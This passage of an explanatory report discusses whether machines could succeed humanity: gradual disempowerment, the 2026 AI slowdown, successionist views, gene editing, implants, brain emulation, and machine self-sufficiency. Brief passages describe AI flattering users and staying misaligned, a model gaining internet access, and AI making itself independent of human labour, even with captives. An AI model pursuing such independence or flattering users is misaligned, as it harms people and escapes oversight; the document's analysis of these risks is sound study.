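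In the economy, the process starts with competition, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human staff, but not for software. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved into more complex work, but AI might be able to do the work they would move into next. Young people would then have less reason to spend years learning a profession, and the shortage of trained workers would give employers another reason to use AI.

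Workers could be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power, so wages may not give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, automation at first raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. Wages then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. AI could also do the work of police and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. Oil wealth does not always make governments less responsive, however. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people for a long time, but Norway still needs Norwegians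 to staff its government and run its economy.

The argument about culture is that AI might let harmful ideas survive without many human followers. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

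People would presumably try to use one system to repair another. A government could, for instance, tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence elections and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that trouble in one system is likely to spread to the others.

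### Whether everyone would lose power

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that it would disempower all humans. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and chips. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If they did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are easily copied, and governments could tax anything above that. The owners could also hire AI to invest for them. On this view, the likely result is a few extremely powerful humans rather than machine succession.

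The essay also raises a good question: how could the leaders of the biggest AI companies and of the United States and China lose power against their will? There are only a few dozen of them, and a truthful AI would warn them. The essay includes one person's rough guess, made after a couple of days' thought, that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI is technically aligned are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

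One answer is that people may keep formal power but lose real power. The British king still gives his assent to every law, but he does not choose the laws. The officials who collect taxes in his name would not let him spend the money. A president who approved a thousand AI recommendations a day could end up in a similar position. But British kings lost power partly through force, not only because their ministers were better informed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This suggests that rulers who notice they are losing power may fight to keep it.

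*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build a better version of the theory, in which humans lose power mainly through cultural change. About twenty companies compete to sell AI, and many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People come to think it is fine for AI to use resources for its own purposes, even pointless ones, because this belief justifies what they are already doing. A cautious minority keeps its investments and its truthful AI, but its share of the world shrinks. This version seems more plausible than one in which nobody understands what is happening. However, it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of copies could be working on the problem, and the essay describes such an in-between state as unlikely to last.

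The essay also disputes the assumption that handing over decisions must be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them. The decisions could well be better, but if people could not take the power back, the handover would still be machine succession, and they would have no remedy if they had misjudged the AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that theories of gradual decline include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that resists the decline, such as people organising, striking, voting and sometimes rioting. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology creates options but people decide whether to take them. Predictions can also change what happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it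 fail. Jedlička therefore expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives.

This makes a smooth transition to machine rule less likely, but who would win remains uncertain. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Resistance would have a much better chance while employers still needed human labour.

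### Whether humanity can decline

People have sometimes refused technologies they could have used. Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is still no credible report of a cloned human baby. Many countries ban human cloning. This restraint has been fairly easy because a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up and would give a country no advantage over its neighbours. AI, by contrast, offers profits and military power within months.

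Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. States can therefore restrain themselves even when the stakes are high. But they have not given these weapons up, and the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

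Inspectors could look for the huge data centres that train AI, as they can for uranium plants. But a trained model is harder to control than a bomb, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

A simple game shows when two rival developers could keep an agreement to pause. Each chooses to pause or race. Each scores 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If they choose only once, racing scores higher whatever the other does. But suppose they choose every year, indefinitely, and each will race forever once the other has broken the agreement. Let d be the weight each gives next year's score relative to this year's. Pausing forever is then worth 3/(1 − d), while breaking the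 agreement is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Pausing is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more, so moderately patient rivals can keep the agreement.

The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement between developers only if each side can see what the other is doing and both expect to keep competing. A developer that believes winning one race would put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear retaliation. Fear of such a lead could therefore destroy an agreement even if no such lead were possible.

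A refusal would also have to last. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. This favours Sutton's view over long periods, unless people use the time to strengthen the ban or learn how to build AI they can control.

### The slowdown of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to test whether they could restrain themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk expressed support. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, after a model gained access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

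On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work while continuing smaller-scale research. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones.

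Amodei wants the law to go further. His proposals, as reported by UA.News, include independent evaluators working inside companies, government power to block dangerous models, and an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. He compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. If a new generation normally took six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

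OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise these limits as safety improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

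OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans, although they were far less capable at most other things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

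The slowdown may not last. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down, though his company would sell fewer chips if it did. An agreement among rivals to slow down might also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. However, investors did not immediately react badly to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it was announced, although other good news for the company came out that day too.

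Governments have done less. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). AI was at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with President Xi of China that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios then reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on the subject and planned a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither the accord with the companies nor the agreement with China limits what anyone may build.

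By early December, companies had shown that they could accept some disadvantage and slow down for a few weeks, but none had yet shown that it would do so for years while a rival pulled ahead.

### People who want machines to take over

Some people think humanity should accept being succeeded by machines, and Sutton encourages people to feel positive about it. He sees AI as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, then planets, then life. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them. He also warns against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first.

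Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and we would still object to handing them the future. He compared AI to children, saying that parents should not plan their children's lives in detail but are right to try to shape their values. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but suggested that any change should be voluntary.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. He argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be the best beings to carry it forward. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but we can't tell from this how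 many agreed. One researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he would accept human extinction, because AI learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

A related movement called effective accelerationism began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some well-known investors have praised it, though many of its supporters may simply like fast technological progress. Altman once joked to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". When Altman called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, he wrote that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more.

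Elon Musk's remarks suggest that he expects machine succession more than he wants it. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting to letting digital minds take over. Musk has also said that he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to help people merge with AI.

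Vox objects to Faggella's appeal to the universe, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to humans. A commenter in *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* replies that anyone who says what makes things valuable must accept that other beings might have more of it, so it would be wrong to rule out every form of succession now. This is a fair point about what might be good in principle, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose succession on people who object. Nor does it make an irreversible decision wise while so little is known about whether machines are conscious.

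*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionist views might spread. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and people may feel better if they can see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This could be true of some successionists, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Many people who dismiss the danger may be comforting themselves too.

Opponents of succession include people who agree on little else. Pope Leo has urged people to remain "profoundly human" in the age of AI, while Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter machines under human control. Former congressman Brad Carson said at Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

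Pollsters have asked more about superintelligence than about succession itself. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible. The sponsor's views may have influenced the questions, and people who oppose reckless development could still accept machine successors eventually. But if succession has to be voluntary, as Sutton says it should be, its supporters still need to persuade most of the public.

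## Humans who change themselves: genes, implants and brain emulation

Sutton's forecast of succession covers "augmented humans" as well as machines, and some people who worry about being left behind by AI hope to become augmented themselves. As of 2026, they can look to gene editing, which changes the bodies of future children, implants, which connect a living brain to a computer, and emulation, which would replace the brain with a program. Whether the result would count as machine succession depends on whether the human or the machine part makes the decisions. The chance of augmenting people before machines overtake them depends mostly on how quickly these technologies can work.

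### Editing genes

The usual gene-editing tool, CRISPR, pairs an enzyme that cuts DNA with a strand of RNA that guides it to the right place. When the cell repairs the cut, it either disables the gene or copies in a replacement that scientists supply. Doctors already treat sickle-cell disease by editing patients' blood stem cells, but patients don't pass those changes to their children. Heritable editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on.

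The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui created the only publicly confirmed gene-edited babies, in an attempt to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019, and a court sent He to prison for three years. His data suggested that the twins carried new mutations instead of the protective variant he was aiming for. About 75 countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Even so, a San Francisco company called Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether the procedure can be made safe.

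Raising intelligence would be much harder than changing one gene. Aysu Okbay and her colleagues studied three million people in 2022 and found nearly 4,000 genetic variants associated with how long people stay in education. A typical variant was associated with only 1.4 extra weeks of schooling. If somebody changed 100 of them in one embryo and the effects added up, the child would gain 140 weeks, or 2.7 years. Nobody can yet make 100 accurate edits in an embryo, and the true gain would probably be much smaller because some of these associations reflect the families people grow up in.

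The child would also need about 25 years to grow up and train. A developer that released a new AI model every six months would release 50 in that time. Laboratories might shorten the time between human generations by turning skin cells into eggs and sperm and breeding several generations of embryos in a dish. Japanese researchers have made working eggs from mouse skin cells, but nobody has produced a healthy human embryo this way. Gene editing could change humanity a good deal over the centuries Rees has in mind, but it is unlikely to keep up with AI over the next few decades.

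### Brain implants

Brain-reading implants use electrodes to detect the electrical spikes of nearby neurons. Software learns which patterns accompany an attempt to move or speak, and turns them into cursor movements or words. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and her colleagues counted 67 people who had received such implants in trials by the end of 2023. Neuralink, Musk's company, had another 21 people in its trials by January 2026.

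Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, a newsletter on the field, describes company plans for more than 25,000 channels by 2028. Past progress was slower. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to all 86 billion would take nearly two centuries.

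In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that one of these devices let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97% of the words correct. Neuralink's first patient controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A healthy person using a mouse manages about 10 bits per second.

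More electrodes may not take anyone far beyond that. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2025 that people type, play video games and solve puzzles at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. If they are right, the brain itself sets the limit, and a faster connection to a computer would not speed it up. However, their figure measures behaviour, and an implant might one day pick up thoughts that never become actions.

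### Emulating a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

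To build a brain emulation, researchers would first record neurons firing in living brains. They would then preserve a dead brain, slice it thinly, photograph the slices and trace every neuron and connection to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, they would give each neuron in the diagram a set of equations and adjust these until the model's activity matched the recordings.

Mapping is the most advanced of these steps. In October 2024 researchers completed a connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced one of a male fly, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and others (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain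 a win for neuroscience* gives the total as 166,700 neurons.

Mouse brains are still mostly unmapped. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains some 120,000 neurons and makes up about 0.2% of the brain. The largest such piece of a human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

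Recording of neural activity lags far behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, the record is about half.

In March 2026 the head of a start-up, Eon Systems, nevertheless wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", alongside a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the company ran a simplified model of the fly's brain for 15 milliseconds at a time and read signals from a few hand-picked neurons. These signals selected commands such as "walk forward" and "groom", and a separate model of the body, which could already walk, carried out the commands. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Six months later, ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una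 mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reported that a programmer had used the male fly's connectome to play a video game. The programmer had again decided which neurons would fire the gun.

### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's (86 billion divided by 140,000). Some costs rise faster than the number of neurons, mainly because mammals' neurons are bigger and have more branches. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check the computer's tracing of a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The price per neuron is about $100 for small animals, while for rodents the checking alone costs about $1,000. The last column of the table applies these mouse figures to a human brain, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

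| | Fly | Human, in proportion to neurons | Human, allowing for larger neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 50 million | 31 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Checking by hand | 29 person-years | 18 million person-years | 1.7 billion person-years |
| Cost of the wiring diagram | $14 million | $8.6 trillion | $86 trillion |

Nobody will map a human brain by hand. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80, but a human brain would still need 21 million person-years of it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the full cost of mapping could fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion, close to Schons's estimate of $100 billion for the first one.

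The amount of scanning and storage needed also grows faster than the number of neurons. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume. Images of a whole mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, while images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

The number of processors needed to simulate a brain grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, from about 20 for a simple mouse model to 20,000 for a human one, but moving data between processors becomes a serious problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, and the researchers had to guess most of its wiring from a brain scan.

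Money alone cannot solve the problem of recording neurons in a living brain, because microscopes can image only a few millimetres into living tissue and electrodes damage it. Researchers hope to study small animals to find rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then apply those rules to large brains. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of an animal like a fly could take three to eight years, and the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He adds that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much.

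### Settlers who remake themselves

In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Rees expects the posthuman era to begin with settlers in space. He argues that they would have strong reasons to adapt themselves to different gravity and air, because nowhere else in the solar system is even as comfortable as Antarctica or the top of Everest. They would also be out of reach of regulators on Earth. He thinks adventurers may have bases on Mars or asteroids by 2100, and says we should wish them luck.

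The motive is convincing, but settlers might struggle to act on it. A colony of a few hundred people would have few geneticists, could tolerate few failed experiments on its own children, and would depend on medical equipment from Earth. Rees also writes in the same essay that the practical case for sending people into space weakens as robots improve. Mars may therefore never have many settlers to modify, unless enough people go for the adventure.

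### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson explores what might follow if emulation succeeded before any other kind of human-level AI. He argues that employers would copy the few hundred most productive people many times, and competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running one more. Typical emulations would run at about a thousand times human speed, and the economy might double every month or so. Biological humans would do almost no work, but those who owned property could become rich from their investments. Hanson thinks this era might last only a year or two, which the emulations would experience as a thousand years or more.

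The argument about wages seems sound if nothing limits copying, but whether emulations could find work depends on what they cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that each would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalent chips, mostly for their memory. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 1,000 emulated people. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour, so no employer would choose it over a living worker. Computing would have to become a thousand times cheaper to bring the cost down to $40 an hour.

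By then, emulations would probably have to compete with other AI. The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to match purpose-built AI at cognitive work. An emulation has to reproduce a brain's methods, including the wasteful ones, while an engineer building AI can use whatever method works best. Hanson's economy is therefore most plausible in a world that bans or fails to build other advanced AI.

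### When a tool becomes part of an individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes a kind of merger that needs no surgery. Several times in the history of life, separate things have combined into a new individual that reproduces as a whole. About two billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that power our cells, and they can no longer live alone.

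For people and AI to combine in this way, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection would have to hold for the pairs, not just for each partner. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside rules could impose these conditions on partners that do not yet reproduce together. He cites an experiment in which red and green bacteria shared 60 small wells. Every two days, the researchers discarded the half of the communities whose colour was furthest from an even mix and started two new ones from each survivor. After 35 rounds, the two strains still coexisted. When the researchers instead chose survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

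For humans, the rule could be a law requiring the contents of parents' AI devices to be copied onto their children's. Families would then pass on an AI as well as genes, and selection could act on the two together. Unlike a hammer, which can also be inherited, an AI can learn from its owner and influence whom she marries.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (PNAS, 2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual as they grow more dependent on each other. Humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Hochberg says in the same piece that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening".

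In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers how something a species made, rather than a separate organism, could become part of a new individual. An AI system that never reproduces can change how humans evolve, but it remains a tool or part of the surroundings. AI becomes a partner if it forms lineages of its own and people come to depend on them. It becomes part of a new individual only once the human and the AI reproduce together, so that their offspring inherit the combination.

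Today's AI does not meet that last condition. Children sometimes inherit a phone or a subscription, but nothing ensures that they receive an AI shaped by their parents. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so families differ little in the AI they have. Companies also replace those models long before a child grows up. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper sets out conditions and does not predict that anyone will meet them.

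Even if a law created these conditions tomorrow, selection among families would be slow. If one kind of human–AI pair started at 1% of the population and left 10% more offspring than the rest, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half. Companies could change faster. Rainey suggests that a firm might store its routines and training methods in an AI system, copy the system into new firms and recruit people who fit in with it. Market competition would then favour the firms that left the most successful copies.

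### Whether merger keeps people in charge

According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman has argued that unless people merge with AI, they will be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) promises that an uploaded person could "keep up with AI". Both assume that people who merge with AI or are uploaded will share in the machines' power.

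In Rainey's account, a founding partner can lose control. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and control passed to the nucleus, which came from the other partner. Rainey warns that humans could likewise end up in an "essential but subordinate role", even though they created AI. Humans could be in an even weaker position than mitochondria if machines could get what humans supply from another source.

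Speed is a more immediate problem. Let f be the share of a task that has to go through the living brain, and let the machine part work s times as fast. Compared with the brain alone, the pair then works faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If the machine is 1,000 times as fast as the brain and the brain keeps 10% of the work, the pair is about 10 times as fast as a person. If the brain keeps 1%, the pair is 91 times as fast. A rival that left the brain out would be 1,000 times as fast, so competition would push people to hand over more and more of the work.

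The brain might still contribute judgment that the machine lacks. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since improved so much that human partners add little.

People could also keep a small but decisive role. If the brain handled only a thousandth of the work, such as choosing goals and refusing bad plans, brain and machine together would still be 500 times as fast as a person. The law could help by reserving property and votes for beings with a living brain. But choosing goals takes very few bits per second, so a person can do it with a keyboard, and an implant does not help much. An implant could even undermine its owner's control, because if it can alter what she wants, her approval no longer proves that she is in charge.

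Someone with an implant would also depend on its manufacturer. In 2020 Second Sight stopped supporting the artificial retinas it had sold to more than 350 people, and some lost their restored sight when the devices failed. The Nation raises the question of who would own the computers that run uploaded minds, and who could afford to be uploaded. If only a few people merged with machines, they would rule everyone else, whether or not they still felt human.

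Emulation removes the slow biological part, so its supporters can argue more plausibly that humans could keep pace with AI. An emulated person would still have to compete with AI that doesn't need to preserve a human mind. She could edit her own mind to keep up, but the more of it she replaced, the less of a human being would remain in charge.

### Whether the copy is the same person

The first human emulations will probably be generic minds without any one person's memories. Schons expects researchers to build them by combining data from many brains. Preserving an individual's personality would be a further step, and small errors could alter it. The 2026 memo points out that drugs, hormones and lack of sleep affect how brains learn. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore seem normal at first but gradually develop a different character, as somebody on long-term medication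 might.

Even a perfect emulation of someone's brain might not be the same person. Suppose that scanning destroys Anna's brain, and that an emulation wakes up with all her memories and plans. On one view she has survived, because the continuity of her mind makes her the same person from year to year. But a technician could start a second emulation from the same scan. Both would have equally good claims to be Anna, but they would be two different people, so they cannot both be her. It would be odd if Anna's survival as the first emulation depended on whether someone later started the second.

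The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that identity is not what matters. He thought Anna has what she should care about if someone continues her memories, projects and affections, even if two people do. Others hold that Anna is a living animal and dies with her body, however good the copy. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, 54% regarded uploading as death and 27% as survival.

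Replacing the brain gradually, as Bernal imagined, seems less like dying. If surgeons swapped one neuron at a time for an electronic part, Anna could talk to them throughout, and there would be no obvious moment when she ceased to exist. Yet the finished machine could be identical to one built in an afternoon from a scan. Anyone who thinks she survives the gradual replacement but not the scan has to explain why the speed matters. One possible answer is that a person is a continuous process, like a flame, which remains the same flame as its fuel is replaced but not if it goes out and is relit.

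Someone deciding whether to upload could not find out by experiment if they would survive. Anna's emulation would remember choosing the procedure and would sincerely report that it had worked, whether or not Anna had survived.

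## What machines would need to run without people

Emulated people and AI models are both software, which stops running when its chips fail or the power goes off. In 2026 people still replace the chips, repair the power lines and build the factories that make both. Human-level AI could do all the thinking behind this work and still need people to do the physical work, so its arrival would not by itself produce a lasting successor to humanity.

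To last, a machine civilisation must be able to make, power, repair and copy itself without human labour. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for this material self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. An AI population passes if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

An AI with the skill to pass the test could still fail it, because the result also depends on what people have already handed over to machines. If human crews still built and maintained the power stations, an AI that knew how to do their job might have too few robots to do it. It could gain some time by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually it would have to mine, refine and build. Over longer periods it would also have to find substitutes for materials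 that ran short and protect its power grid from solar storms.

### One chip from quarry to data centre

An advanced AI chip begins as quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. The table follows it from there.

| Stage | What happens | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Diggers extract quartz, and mills crush it | Repair machinery and replace worn parts |
| Refining | A furnace strips out the oxygen, and a chemical plant purifies the silicon to about one foreign atom in a billion | Tend the furnace, fix pumps and pipes |
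| Wafers | A machine pulls one large crystal from molten silicon, and saws cut it into discs | Set up, clean and repair the crystal pullers |
| Patterning | A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits in more than 1,000 steps over about three months | Calibrate and repair the machines, trace faults |
| Packaging | Machines cut the disc into chips and join them to memory | Supply materials, inspect, repair |
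| Data centre | The chip goes into a server with power and cooling | Install racks, run cables, swap failed parts |

Chip factories are already highly automated, and overhead carriers move the silicon wafers from machine to machine in sealed boxes. People are there mostly to deal with problems. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build the lithography machines needed for the finest patterns. Each machine has around 100,000 parts and makes its ultraviolet light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. A self-sufficient AI would have to make the chips, the lithography machines, the mirrors inside those machines, and the tools that polish the mirrors.

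The human work is also spread across many places and jobs. In the Asterisk conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, says that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Other people climb telephone poles or drag fibre through crawl spaces. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the labour of tens of millions of people. Nobody has properly counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. The number matters because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might get by with volunteers or captives.

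### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. The difficulty is that a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. He avoided this by dividing the work among three components:

1. A builder, which can construct any machine from a description of it.
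2. A copier, which duplicates a description without following it.
3. A controller, which runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the new description inside the new machine.

When this machine is given a description of all three components, it builds a second machine with its own copy of the description. The description doesn't have to include itself, because the machine uses it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy. Biologists later established that living cells use DNA in the same two ways. An error in the description would pass to later copies, so such machines could evolve.

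Von Neumann imagined his machine in a storeroom full of ready-made parts. He explained how it could copy its own instructions, but not where the parts would come from. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, could print about half of its own parts, not counting screws, but its owner had to buy the motors and electronics. Measuring closure by weight can be misleading, since a robot that can make 99.9% of its own mass still won't work if the missing 0.1% is its processor.

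### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered engineers at the University of Santa Clara to study, among other things, a factory on the Moon that would copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, describes the design. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tons. Robots would use mirrors to melt lunar soil into a hard floor, then dig up more soil, extract metals from it and cast parts from metal and molten rock. Other robots would assemble these parts into a second factory under a roof of solar cells, in roughly a year.

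The team thought the factory might make 90 to 96% of its own mass. The rest, such as computer chips and precision parts, could come from Earth. The engineers called these parts "vitamins", because a body needs vitamins in small amounts but can't make them itself.

Even at 96% closure, lunar factories would depend heavily on Earth. If their number doubled every year, one factory would become 1,024 in ten years, with 512 of them built in the tenth year. At 4 to 10 tons of imported parts each, those 512 would need between 2,000 and 5,100 tons from Earth that year, and the next year's factories would need twice as much. If the shipments stopped, no new factories could be built, and the existing ones would stop one by one as their chips failed. NASA never built the factory, so its closure figure remains an estimate. Machines on Earth would have the most trouble with much the same parts that the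 engineers planned to import.

### Robots in 2026

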